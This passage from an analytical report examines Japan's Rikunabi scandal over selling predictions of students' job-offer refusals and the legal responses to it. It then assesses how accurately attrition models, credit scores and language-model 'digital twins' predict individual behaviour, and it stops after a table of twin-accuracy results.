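Recruit Career planned to get consent by changing the privacy policy that students accepted on various Rikunabi screens, but in March 2019 it failed to update some of those screens. Students who had registered earlier and then didn't use functions such as event booking or online tests never saw the new wording. If they had also applied to a client of the service, Recruit Career passed on their scores without valid consent. This affected 7,983 people, about 11% of everyone the company scored and 13% of the 2020 class.

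The old and new texts were fairly similar. The old one said that Recruit Career might analyse cookie information and provide it to client companies for recruiting activities. The new one said that the company might analyse registered personal information and activity history to give clients "information that supports recruiting activities". Both promised that nobody would use the information for selection, but neither mentioned that Recruit Career would estimate how likely a student was to refuse an employer and give that employer the estimate. The other 89% of the people scored had therefore agreed, if at all, to a much vaguer description of what the company did with their data.

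### How the service ended

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection regulator, questioned Recruit Career on 9 July 2019, and the company suspended the service on 31 July. On 1 August the business newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* (*Nikkei*) reported that Rikunabi was giving companies the probability that students would decline job offers, without explaining this to the students. Recruit Career replied that it was pausing the service while it worked out a fuller explanation, which suggested that the service might resume. The next day the Tokyo Labour Bureau, a local branch of the labour ministry, began investigating, and company staff found the fault in the privacy policy. On 4 August Recruit Career decided to close the service for good.

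It then asked clients to delete the data, apologised to the 7,983 students, and opened a website where students could check whether it had scored them. Kudo and colleagues note that the company apologised for betraying students' trust, not for breaking the law. The education minister said students may not have expected companies to receive such influential information without their knowledge.

Reporters and social media users also pursued the buyers. Honda was the first client named, on 9 August, followed by Toyota, YKK, Aflac and Resona. On 20 August *Akahata*, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, published an editorial, which Japan Press Weekly published in English as *Rules on companies’ customer profiling necessary to safeguard privacy* (2019). As the title indicates, the newspaper wanted rules on profiling, not only better consent forms.

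### Which rules the authorities found broken

The commission acted first, on 26 August 2019, with a formal *recommendation* under Article 42(1) of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. It gave three reasons:

- Recruit Career had designed the service without considering how the law applied to exchanging personal data with clients, and so had not taken the security measures that Article 20 required.
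- Its procedures for changing the privacy policy were so weak that it neither prevented nor noticed the mistake, which also breached Article 20.
- It had given 7,983 people's personal data to third parties without their consent, in breach of Article 23(1).

On the same day, the commission issued *guidance*, a milder step, under Article 41. It found the privacy policy's explanation unclear and told the company to give users clear enough information to decide whether to consent. Kudo and colleagues point out that the commission did not specify whether it meant the policy students saw or the one they should have seen. If it meant both, students would not have been properly informed even if the company had updated the policy without error.

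The recommendation to Recruit Career was the commission's first, according to MLex's *Recruit Career receives Japan privacy commission's first corrective recommendation for data misuse* (2019). The commission could not fine the company at that time. The law scholar Taro Komukai explains the sanctions in *個人情報保護法制の概要と職業安定法との関係* (2021), a presentation to the labour ministry. A breach could lead to a recommendation and then an order, and only someone who disobeyed an order could be punished, with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen.

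The Tokyo Labour Bureau followed with an administrative directive on 6 September. According to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019), a notice from the parent company, the bureau found that the service violated the Employment Security Act and the guidelines under it. It instructed Recruit Career to check all its job advertising and placement businesses for violations, answer students' questions properly, and run its businesses in line with their main purpose. The notice does not specify which articles were violated. Japan Press Weekly's *Online job information site operator instructed on privacy abuse* (2019) describes the violation as misuse of students' browsing records. Kudo and colleagues call the bureau's wording ambiguous, but connect it with the duty under Article 5-4 to manage job-seekers' personal information properly.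 They also read it as a reminder that an intermediary must serve students as well as employers.

The labour ministry went further in a request it sent to the whole industry on the same day. In a passage Komukai quotes, it discussed companies that tell employers, before they decide whom to accept, about a student's job-hunting, information-gathering and interests, including dealings with other employers. The ministry thought that if students didn't know about this, and hadn't consented or had little choice but to consent, it was likely to weaken their position towards the employer, cause anxiety and make them more timid in looking for work. It added that consent would not immediately solve the problem and that the services might breach Article 51(2) of the Employment Security Act, which forbids job agencies to disclose personal information without good reason. It asked companies to stop running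 such services.

This is close to the bargaining argument for treating choice predictions as a separate harm, since the ministry objected to what the employer learns and when. But the request covers information supplied before the employer decides whether to accept the student, so it doesn't clearly reach a score that arrives after an offer. It also describes information about what students are doing now and doesn't mention estimates of what they will decide. Finally, it is only a request, and the ministry wrote only that such services *might* break the law.

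The industry accepted it without public resistance. *『求人メディア適正化セミナー』開催報告* (2020), a report by the industry's trade body, the Association of Job Information of Japan, describes a February 2020 seminar where a Recruit Career executive apologised to the association's members. He attributed the failure to poor governance, which had led the company to overlook the students' point of view, and promised a review committee with the power to veto new services.

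On 4 December 2019, the commission issued a second recommendation to both Recruit Career and Recruit, the parent company that had entrusted Recruit Career with running the service. Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019) explains that this recommendation dealt with every aspect the August measures had left out. The notice cites Article 42(1), the power to recommend, but does not state which duty the two companies had breached.

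Recruit had also bought scores for its own hiring. In that role, it received guidance from the commission under Article 41 for failing to tell applicants properly why it was using their personal information, and for inadequate legal checks before it gave personal data to outsiders. The recipient of a prediction, as well as the predictor, therefore had duties.

According to Recruit's accounts of these measures, no authority found that predicting a student's decision was unlawful in itself. The findings concerned consent, security, explanations, and the proper role of a job agency.

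### Is hesitation a secret?

Employment law offered one way to object to the score itself. Job sites must take special care with a job-seeker's secrets and must not pass them on without good reason. The labour ministry's operating rules, *募集情報等提供事業の運営*, define a secret as a fact that is not generally known and that the person has, judged objectively, a considerable interest in keeping from others. The ministry's examples include someone's place of origin, the political party they support and how much they have borrowed.

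Kudo and colleagues argue that a student's hesitation over an offer may meet both conditions. Her interests and the employer's can conflict, so she benefits if the employer doesn't know she is wavering, and she is unlikely to announce it. A score that reveals her hesitation would then deserve a high level of protection. The labour bureau had not said whether scores or cookies counted as secrets.

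Kudo and colleagues also report the opposing view, that the score is an evaluation and not itself personal information. On this view, Recruit Career shared its opinion of the student, much as a teacher does in a reference, and revealed nothing she had kept to herself. People who hold this view can add that tight restrictions on analysis would make useful profiling difficult. Kudo and colleagues accept that concern but observe that people are more likely to believe an accurate analysis, so better predictions put the student's interests at greater risk.

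The distinction between settled and unsettled facts explains part of this disagreement. The student's hesitation today is settled and fits the ministry's definition well, but she can't be keeping next month's decision secret, because she hasn't made it yet. The argument from secrecy therefore applies to inferences about her present state of mind and to disclosure of the browsing that suggests it. A student who is set on joining the company but wrongly gets four stars from the model may be hurt more than anyone by the score, yet the argument does little for her because she has no hesitation to hide.

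Calling a score an evaluation did not take it outside data protection law, at least once it was attached to a named student. Employers had already supplied the names of the 7,983 students, so the score was the new information Recruit Career gave them, and the commission still treated this as giving personal data to a third party. The evaluation argument is stronger under the Employment Security Act's rule on secrets, because the ministry's definition of a secret requires a fact.

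### What the 2020 amendment changed

The commission had begun a three-yearly review of the data protection act in January 2019, months before the scandal. Its summary of the resulting plan, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直し 制度改正大綱（概要）*, includes two changes relevant to the Rikunabi case. The amendment became law on 12 June 2020 and took effect on 1 April 2022, according to the explanatory slides *令和２年改正個人情報保護法について* (2022).

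One change covers data that doesn't identify anyone to the sender but does to the recipient. If the sender expects the recipient to link the data to a particular person, the transfer now requires that person's consent. The recipient normally obtains the consent, and the sender must confirm it. The version of DMP Follow that ran until February 2019 depended on this kind of transfer. Today an employer would need the student's consent before receiving a score for "applicant 10001" that it could match to her name.

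The other change forbids businesses from using personal information improperly. It could cover an employer that uses a score to pressure students out of applying elsewhere, but is less likely to cover one that only phones the students with the most stars.

The amendment also made it easier for people to demand that a business stop using their data, and raised the maximum fine for companies to 100 million yen. But it left a wide gap for choice predictions. Komukai observes that under Japanese law, a person's wishes matter almost only when a business transfers their data or changes the purpose for which it uses them. An employer that builds its own model from its own applicants' records does neither, as long as its announced purpose covers the prediction, so it could produce the same star ratings as Recruit Career without asking anyone for consent.

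Employment law also changed. Since 1 October 2022, job sites have had to notify the authorities that they are operating, and anyone who collects job-seekers' personal information for recruitment has had to state why, according to the government leaflet *雇用仲介サービス利用のチェックポイント*. Under the labour ministry's operating rules, a site must describe its purposes specifically enough for an ordinary job-seeker to foresee what will happen to her information, so "for our job information business" is too vague. It may not refuse to serve people who reject uses that the service doesn't need. Continuing to use a site after seeing its terms does not count as consent, and a site that changes its terms should give users time and explain the alternatives to agreeing. Recruit Career's handling of its March 2019 update would fall short of several of these standards.

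### The 2026 amendment

Parliament passed a much larger revision of the data protection act on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it on 17 July. Some of the penalties start on 17 January 2027, and the main part will take effect on a date the government has yet to set, no later than 16 July 2028. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe goes through the revision article by article in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026). PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* stresses that the act also binds foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan when offering goods or services there.

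The commission will be able to impose administrative fines for the first time. It can fine a business for listed kinds of conduct, such as giving personal data to third parties without the necessary consent, but only if the conduct affected more than 1,000 people, the business failed to take due care to prevent it, and the harm to people's rights was more than slight. The amount depends on what the business gained, not on its turnover. Security failures can't lead to a fine, an exclusion that drew strong criticism in parliament.

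These rules would produce a modest penalty in the Rikunabi case. Two of the three reasons for the August recommendation were security failures, so they would not count. The transfer of data on 7,983 people would count, and a company that had not checked how the law applied could hardly claim due care. If all 34 clients paid Takeda's price for a full year, Recruit Career earned 136 to 170 million yen. If the commission attributed only 13% of that to the violation, matching the share of the 2020 class who had not consented, the gain would be about 17 to 22 million yen. Watanabe expects calculating gains to be one of the hard questions in practice. In 2019, Recruit Holdings expected the affair to have no significant effect on its annual results.

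The revision also creates a category called *contactable person-related information*, which covers data that does not identify a person but could be used to reach them, such as a telephone number, email address or online identifier. Businesses may not obtain such data by deception, or use it in ways likely to encourage or induce unlawful or improper acts. Watanabe warns that a system could well break this rule if it picks out people who find it hard to say no, or who are psychologically vulnerable, and then contacts them. The rule therefore comes close to regulating one use of choice predictions. But the usual rules on stating purposes and on people's access to their data do not directly apply to this category, and breaking the new prohibition does not in itself lead to a fine.

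Recruit Career had provided DMP Follow to its clients under outsourcing contracts, and some experts worried that it had mixed the personal information of different clients' applicants. The revised act directly forbids contractors to handle the personal information they receive beyond what the contracted work requires. Watanabe's examples of forbidden handling include pooling several clients' data for analysis and using it to train models for other customers.

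The other provision lets businesses share personal data without consent to produce statistics, which includes some development of AI models. It bears on a question that a Japanese law firm raised in August 2019 in *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter Vol.2* (2019), which was whether it had been lawful to train the Rikunabi model, as well as to use it. The August findings covered the students whose scores went to employers, but not the earlier applicants whose records were used to train the models. Under the new provision, the result must not be information about individuals. According to Watanabe, AI that scores individual job applicants is in principle outside the exception, while the training of general-purpose models may fall within it. A model built only to score applicants would probably not qualify, but the commission still has to write the detailed rules.

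The revision doesn't regulate profiling as such. Watanabe's companion newsletter, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026), includes it among the matters that parliament left for later. The debates centred on the statistics exception, especially whether businesses should be able to share medical histories without consent. Profiling did come up in the upper house, where members discussed systems that might link parents' income to children's school results and so lead to discrimination. The government also assured members that scoring individuals would not count as producing statistics.

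Both houses then adopted 14-point resolutions alongside the bill. The fifth point in each asks the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, taking account of foreign laws such as the EU's. Such resolutions are not binding, though Watanabe expects them to shape the commission's rules. Both resolutions give the example of inferring someone's existing beliefs from the advertisements she has viewed or the things she has bought. Neither mentions predictions of what a person will decide, even though the country's best-known profiling scandal was about such predictions. Watanabe lists profiling among the topics for the next review, which is due three years after the act takes effect and so might not come until 2031.

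### What one case can show

What angered people differed from what the authorities found unlawful. *Nikkei*'s report, the minister's remark and *Akahata*'s editorial all concerned employers secretly learning how likely students were to turn them down. The commission's August findings would have been much the same if Recruit Career had sent out some other personal data by mistake. If the company had updated every screen and explained plainly that it would estimate each student's chance of declining and tell the employer, the data protection objections would largely have disappeared, but employers would have received the same predictions.

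The labour ministry would still have objected, because it did not think that consent solved the problem. Its objection is the strongest support in the case for recognizing a separate harm. The officials were considering the relationship between a job-seeker and an employer, which suggests that a rule against that harm may fit better in employment law than in data protection law. But no court has tested their reasoning in this case, and they were describing a possible harm rather than one that had occurred.

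Neither the published findings nor Kudo and colleagues' account identifies a student who lost an offer or received a worse one because of her score. This doesn't prove that nobody did. A rejected applicant could not have known that she had been given four stars, and an employer that used the stars for selection would have had good reason to hide it, because it had promised not to. To find out, an investigator would have needed scores and hiring decisions from several clients, to compare students whom recruiters rated equally but whose scores differed. From 5 August 2019 Recruit Career asked its clients to delete the data, which protected the students but made such a comparison harder.

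The damage to the company's reputation is better documented. *Nikkei* surveyed students after the scandal, and about 40% of current and prospective job seekers said they would use Rikunabi less. Some universities stopped inviting Recruit Career's staff to give talks or recommending its services to students. The survey is limited as evidence of harm from prediction because it recorded students' intentions rather than their behavior, and it could not separate anger about the predictions from anger about the missing consent. It does suggest that many students felt wronged whether or not they could show that they had lost a job.

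The case is also a poor guide to how common such predictions are, because of how it came to light. Recruit Career was selling scores to dozens of other companies, so the commission could investigate it under the law on transfers between companies. An employer that scores its own applicants or staff makes no such transfers and has no clients for a newspaper to name. Thirty-four companies accepted scores from a trial product within 17 months, so there was demand for these predictions, but we can't tell from the Rikunabi case how many employers now make them in-house.

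## How accurately organisations' scores predict quitting and default

Outsiders can't check Recruit Career's stars, but researchers and companies have tested similar scores on staff and loan records that already show who left or stopped paying. Their published accuracy figures for quitting range from 63% to over 95%, but these figures mean little unless the reader also knows what share of staff left.

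### Accuracy and the base rate

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 of them leave in a year. That rate is realistic. The local news site Rdg.Today reports that 10.1% of workers in the UK's National Health Service left in the year to September 2024. A model flags 70 of the 100 leavers and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who stay. It is right about those 70 and the 720 stayers it did not flag, so its *accuracy*, the share of all people it classifies correctly, is 79%. Predicting that nobody will leave would be 90% accurate but would identify no leavers.

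Precision is more informative here. Of the 250 people flagged, 70 (28%) leave and the other 180 (72%) would have stayed. Of the 750 people not flagged, 30 (4%) leave. A flagged employee is therefore seven times as likely to leave as an unflagged one, but will probably stay.

Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on how the firm uses the list. A manager with time for 250 career conversations would reach 70 leavers by using the list and about 25 by picking names at random. If she instead stopped training for everyone on the list, she would penalise 180 people who were not going to leave.

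Moving the cut-off changes all these percentages, so researchers often report the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If the scores of leavers and stayers follow bell curves of the same width, the model in this example has an AUC of about 0.83.

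### Tests on employers' own staff records

Many papers on predicting resignations use invented data. IBM released a fictional set of staff records for practice, and researchers still use versions of it, as in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*. A model that does well on such data has recovered patterns that the data's creators put there. Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants* that researchers resort to invented data because privacy rules are strict and companies treat personnel data as strategically sensitive.

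Models do worse on real records. In *Machine Learning Applied to NHS Electronic Staff Records Identifies Key Areas*, Milsom, Zasada and colleagues (2025) studied 48,293 yearly observations from 2018 to 2024 at Ashford and St Peter's, an NHS trust that runs two hospitals near London. They left out people who died or were made redundant. Their model used ten items, including age, salary, length of service, sick days and distance to work, to predict who would leave within 12 months, with an AUC of 0.65. It flagged half of the leavers and 27% of the stayers. Since 11% of staff left each year, about one in five of those flagged would leave. Milsom and colleagues conclude that the model would not be suitable for predictions about individual staff.

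*Machine learning with real-world HR data* (Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli, 2024) used 36 months of records on about 20,000 employees of a German federal agency. Each record covered one employee in one month, and the models had to predict whether that person would resign within the next six months. The researchers trained the models on earlier months and tested them on the last six. The best one, a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, found 52% of the resignations, and 18% of its resignation predictions were correct.

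| | Share who leave | Leavers flagged | Stayers flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of assuming nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example firm | 10% | 70% | 20% | 28% | 79% | 90% |
| Ashford and St Peter's | 11% | 50% | 27% | about 19% | 70% | 89% |
| German agency | about 1% | 52% | about 2% | 18% | about 97% | about 99% |

The two real models have almost the same precision, but the German one ranks people far better. Resignations were so rare at the agency that picking records at random would have given a precision of about 1%, so the model did about 18 times as well as chance, while the hospital model did less than twice as well. In all three rows, assuming that nobody leaves is more accurate than using the model.

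There are two reasons to discount the German result somewhat as evidence that an employer can foresee a decision to resign. First, complete absence from work was an early sign of resignation, and one of the high-risk employees Heidemann and colleagues describe had not worked at all in the previous month. Someone who has stopped coming to work may have already decided to leave. In such cases the model is partly detecting a decision already made, which helps an employer plan for a vacancy but doesn't show that the model can predict a choice before anyone makes it. Second, the study counted monthly records, so one resignation could produce several correct predictions.

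The study also found that the more accurate model was harder to interpret. A single decision tree, which a manager can read as a series of yes-or-no rules, identified only 15% of the resignations. The researchers used separate methods to estimate which traits had raised each employee's score, but they warn that these explanations are approximations and urge caution in using them to justify decisions about individuals. An employee would therefore find it harder to contest a score from the more accurate model.

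Very high accuracy figures on real data also need checking. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues had 5,767 records from an Italian financial company, including 309 resignations, and their random forest came close to a perfect AUC. The records of people who stayed ran from January 2012 to June 2019, but the resignations all dated from 2019 onwards. If pay scales or job titles changed over those years, a model could score well by recognising recent records. The researchers acknowledge that the mismatch kept them from studying change over time. They also had to drop items such as education, because the company deletes them when somebody leaves. If they had kept those items, the model could have identified leavers from the missing values.

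### The award-winning NHS tool and other claims

In January 2024 the Royal Berkshire NHS trust and the University of Reading funded a project to predict which of the trust's staff would leave and to design ways of keeping them (University of Reading, *Collaborative Innovation Fund award winners*, 2024). The resulting tool won a prize at the UK's National AI Awards in June 2026. *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (University of Reading, 2026) describes it as an early warning system for managers at the trust, which has about 7,500 staff. The tool estimates how likely each person is to resign and lists the factors behind the estimate.

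The AI Summit London's *The National AI Awards* (2026) records that the judges praised the tool's "predictive accuracy", but neither the university's announcement nor the organiser's gives a figure. The judges may have seen one, since they also praised the entry's documentation. Until the team publishes its tests, the result from Ashford and St Peter's, another hospital trust in south-east England, is a reasonable first guess at the tool's accuracy. The Reading team may have had better data, though.

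The headline of *Award-winning AI model is revealing why healthcare workers leave their jobs* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report of the prize on the technology site TechRadar, claimed that the system could predict resignations before workers decide to leave. Testing that would require knowing when each person decided, which staff records don't contain. The trust's resignations also vary from year to year, rising 47% from about 590 in 2019–20 to 865 in 2021–22, according to Local Berkshire. A model fitted to the earlier year could still have ranked staff sensibly by their risk of leaving two years later, but its probabilities would have been much too low.

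NHS SBS, a company that provides business services to NHS organisations, says that its model for the Medway trust predicts with 95% accuracy which employees are at increased risk of leaving. The trust has over 1,300 nurses, and 14% of them leave each year. If the 95% covers a full year, the model performs very well. About 182 nurses would leave, the model would be wrong about only 65 people, and at least 73% of the nurses it flagged would actually leave. But NHS SBS says only that it tested the model over "a given period". In a single quarter, about 3.5% of the nurses would leave, so predicting that nobody would leave would be 96.5% accurate, which is better than the model.

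NHS SBS also says that it refined the model until it reached 95% accuracy. Anyone who keeps adjusting a model against the same test data will eventually fit it to chance patterns in those data, and it will then do worse on new staff. The company gives the example of a nurse with a 75% "flight risk", but an overall accuracy figure can't show whether such numbers are well calibrated.

Public Sector Innovation Week's *Retaining the skills of junior doctors through AI and machine learning* (2024) reports a much lower accuracy, 63%, for a model that the consultancy Transform built with Health Education England, the body then responsible for training health staff, from over 10 million records. We can't tell whether this model is worse than Medway's without base rates and precision, because a model that finds most leavers but raises many false alarms can easily have an accuracy of 63%.

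E3zine's *Know More, Plan Better!* gives a more useful number from a pilot that the Windhoff Group, an IT company, ran with Germany's federal pension insurer. A model trained on data from before June 2020 would have detected departures in the second half of that year with a hit rate of 12.5%, according to E3 Magazine, and it found more than half of the departures unrelated to age. If "hit rate" means precision, seven in eight flagged employees stayed. The dates and the share of leavers found closely match those reported by Heidemann and colleagues. Both may describe the same agency, so the pilot should not count as separate confirmation.

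Crunchr, which sells such software, says in *Predicting Employee Turnover* that predictions from core staff data are rarely precise enough to justify high-stakes decisions about one person. This carries some weight, since a vendor has little to gain from understating what its field can do. Employers still score individuals on a large scale. DefenseScoop reports that the US Army was fielding a model that estimates how likely every person on active duty is to leave, and Gelder, Marcusse and colleagues (2023), in *Retention Prediction Model*, present it as a forecast for individual soldiers.

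### How well credit scores separate payers from defaulters

Lenders have advantages over employers because they see a payment every month, have records on millions of borrowers, and learn fairly soon whether a loan went bad. Even so, the scores of people who pay and people who don't overlap a great deal.

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), by the economist Tobias Berg and colleagues, tested how well scores predicted default, using about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. About 1% of the customers defaulted. A conventional credit bureau's score had an AUC of 0.683. The researchers also built a score from data that any website can collect, such as the customer's device type, email provider and time of purchase, and it had an AUC of 0.696. Combining the two scores raised the AUC to 0.736, so the website data added information that the credit bureau's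 score lacked.

That is a real improvement, but it doesn't make individual defaults predictable. Under the bell-curve assumption, a score that flags 60% of future defaulters and 20% of everyone else has an AUC of about 0.78, which is better than the shop's combined score. But as calculated earlier, fewer than 3% of the British cardholders it flags would default.

Lenders use such scores anyway because they don't need to be right about each borrower. Suppose a lender earns £50 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £1,000 on each default. It breaks even when about 4.8% of the loans default. If 6% of a group will default, lending to the group loses money, so the lender will refuse all of them, including the 94% who would have repaid. A policy can therefore be profitable despite low precision, but most of the people refused have a justified grievance if they take the refusal as a forecast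 that they won't pay.

Better models help some borrowers more than others. In *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity* (2024), Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy compared a widely used US credit score with a machine-learning model. They found that the conventional score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores, and that their own model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson argued that scores are less reliable for disadvantaged groups mainly because their credit files contain little information. If so, a better model can predict more accurately from a thin file, but further progress depends on collecting more information about borrowers, who may object to that for other reasons.

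Refused applicants also make a score's accuracy hard to measure, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, a 2003 paper by John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas, used data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone to compare a model built from all applicants with one built only from those a normal lender would have approved. The two were almost equally accurate at the lender's usual cut-off. Models trained only on the safest applicants made worse predictions for the whole group, and tests on similarly safe applicants greatly overstated how good those models were, so a cautious lender can get excellent test results from a poor score.

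### Why accuracy stalls

Rare outcomes explain low precision, but not why the rankings aren't better. Much of what makes people leave or default happens after the predictor has collected the data, or never enters the data. Milsom and colleagues mention sudden changes in personal circumstances and bad team cultures. Ganong and Noel found that life events contributed to nearly all mortgage defaults, and a bank's payment records can't show a divorce that hasn't happened yet. Of 4,735 NHS leavers, 44% left because they were dissatisfied with the job or the organisation, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS leavers 'care too much not too little'*. The rest had other reasons, which a more detailed record of their working lives might not have revealed.

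The best-known test of how far data can go is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and many colleagues published in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The Fragile Families study had followed more than 4,000 US children and their families since birth, collecting thousands of items on each. The organisers gave research teams the data up to the child's ninth year and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15:

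- the child's school grades;
- the child's perseverance, or "grit";
- the family's material hardship;
- whether the family faced eviction;
- whether the main caregiver lost a job;
- whether the main caregiver took job training.

The teams saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used advanced machine learning. Compared with predicting the average for everybody, the best entries reduced the squared error by about a fifth for hardship and grades, and by only about 5% for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by a researcher. The teams also tended to make the same mistakes about the same families, which suggests that the families' data limited accuracy more than the teams' methods did.

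The Challenge is a limited guide to predicting resignations and loan defaults. Its outcomes were measured about six years after the data used to predict them, whereas an employer predicts a year ahead or less. Its sample of a few thousand families is also small for machine learning, and only one of its six outcomes, taking job training, is mostly a person's own decision.

Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, published in 2024. They concluded that many life outcomes are likely to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because important events happen after the data end and partly because surveys miss things that matter. For *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, researchers in Denmark led by Germans Savcisens trained a model like those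 used for language on national registers, which record health, education, jobs and income day by day. It predicted early death much better than earlier methods had. These results are compatible because better records can reduce uncertainty without removing it, and because illness and age lead to death more directly than anything in a personnel file leads to resignation.

Tests on past records can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas (2020) points out in *Predicting the Future* that researchers often split one set of records at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same period, so the model only has to find a pattern that already exists. Treating the result as a forecast assumes, without saying so, that the pattern will last. Testing on later data, as Heidemann and colleagues did, is a stricter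 check, but it does not guarantee that the model will stay accurate in the years that follow.

### From ranking a group to judging one employee

A good test of these scores can show an employer whether flagged staff leave more often than others, by how much, and whether total departures come close to the forecast. When a reviewer doubted the practical value of their model, Milsom and colleagues compared it to car insurance, where a company predicts individual accidents very weakly but can still tell which characteristics go with risk. The comparison is fair for workforce planning, but it also shows how odd it would be to treat a flagged employee as though she had already quit.

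None of these tests can show whether a particular employee will resign. Of the 250 employees flagged in the example firm, 70 will leave and 180 won't, and the score doesn't help a manager tell them apart beyond ranking them. Her own judgment may be no more accurate. Rona-Tas cites a review of 136 studies comparing statistical predictions with those of trained experts, in which the experts were more accurate in only 6%. He adds that predicting better than people do is a low bar. The weakness of the scores is therefore a reason to be careful about any step that would hurt an employee who was going to stay, but not a reason to go back to hunches.

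Past records also can't show whether the score changed what happened. Milsom and colleagues suggest that some of their model's false alarms may have been people who meant to leave until management persuaded them to stay. Suppose managers in the example firm talk to all 250 flagged employees, and 20 of the 70 who would have left change their minds. Then 50 of the 250 leave, and the model's precision drops from 28% to 20%, although the firm used it well. Suppose instead that managers stop giving the 250 interesting work, and 20 who would have stayed resign in frustration. Precision rises to 36%, so the model looks more accurate because of the harm done by using it. Telling these cases apart requires a randomly chosen comparison group, as in the bus company example.

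## How accurately language models predict what a particular person will do

The staff and credit models learned from thousands of earlier cases with records of who left or stopped paying. A large language model can make a prediction about one employee without such records. However, researchers have mostly tested how well language models reproduce a person's survey answers, and rarely how well the models predict what the person goes on to do.

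### Two ways to make a general model predict one person

The simplest method is to put information about the person into the model's prompt, such as a short description, an interview transcript, old survey answers or a collection of messages, and ask the model to answer as that person would. Most digital twins work this way. In an example from *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026), the model is given a description of a 37-year-old man in Tennessee, including his job, schooling, family, health and religion, and asked whether he owns or rents his home. A user could ask about a future choice in the same way, such as whether he will move next year.

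In the other method, *fine-tuning*, developers change the general model itself by training it further on the recorded answers or choices of many people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a leading example, Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Users can also give a fine-tuned model details about one person.

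Either method lets an organisation make predictions without its own scoring system. A firm with 12 employees has had too few resignations to fit a model to, but its manager can describe a colleague to a chatbot in a paragraph. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies whether models' explanations help people predict the models' answers, includes a similar example. It describes a woman in her thirties with an entry-level sales job, low pay and less than two years at the company, and asks two general models whether she is likely to leave soon. Both answered yes. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed to her low pay in a junior job at her age.

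Those answers are plausible, but the example did not test whether they were right. The question set no date, so a manager who asked it would not know when to check the answer. In most workplaces, most people stay in any given year, so ordinary risk factors are weak evidence that a particular person will leave.

### The interview study and normalised accuracy

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) drew more attention to digital twins than any other study. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life and views on society. The researchers gave each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The participants and these digital twins then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and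 behaviour. Two weeks later the participants answered all the questions again.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers judged each twin against the person's own consistency. *Normalised accuracy* is the share of questions on which the twin agrees with the person, divided by the share on which the person agrees with themselves two weeks later. On the General Social Survey the twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own:

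68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

In an average set of 177 answers, the twin got about 122 right, while the person repeated about 144 of their own when asked again. The widely repeated claim that the twins were 85% accurate is based on the ratio of 122 to 144.

Even random guessing would match 27% of the answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Twins built only from age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or roughly 102 right answers out of 177. The two-hour interview therefore added about 20 correct answers per person.

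Normalised accuracy can also be high when a twin does not distinguish between people at all. Suppose 90 of 100 employees say they expect to stay in their job this year, and 95 of the 100 would give the same answer two weeks later. A twin that says "stay" for everybody matches 90% of the answers and has a normalised accuracy of 0.95, but it misses all ten employees who are thinking of leaving.

### Twins that answer like the average person

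Other researchers have tested twins on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues built by asking about 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In the first test, the twins were about 72% accurate, with a normalised accuracy of 0.88. But Toubia and colleagues did not compare them with simpler predictors, and the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

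Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a particular job. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one of six possible steps and scored 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the twins put people in the right order.

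| What the model knew about the person | Average closeness | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

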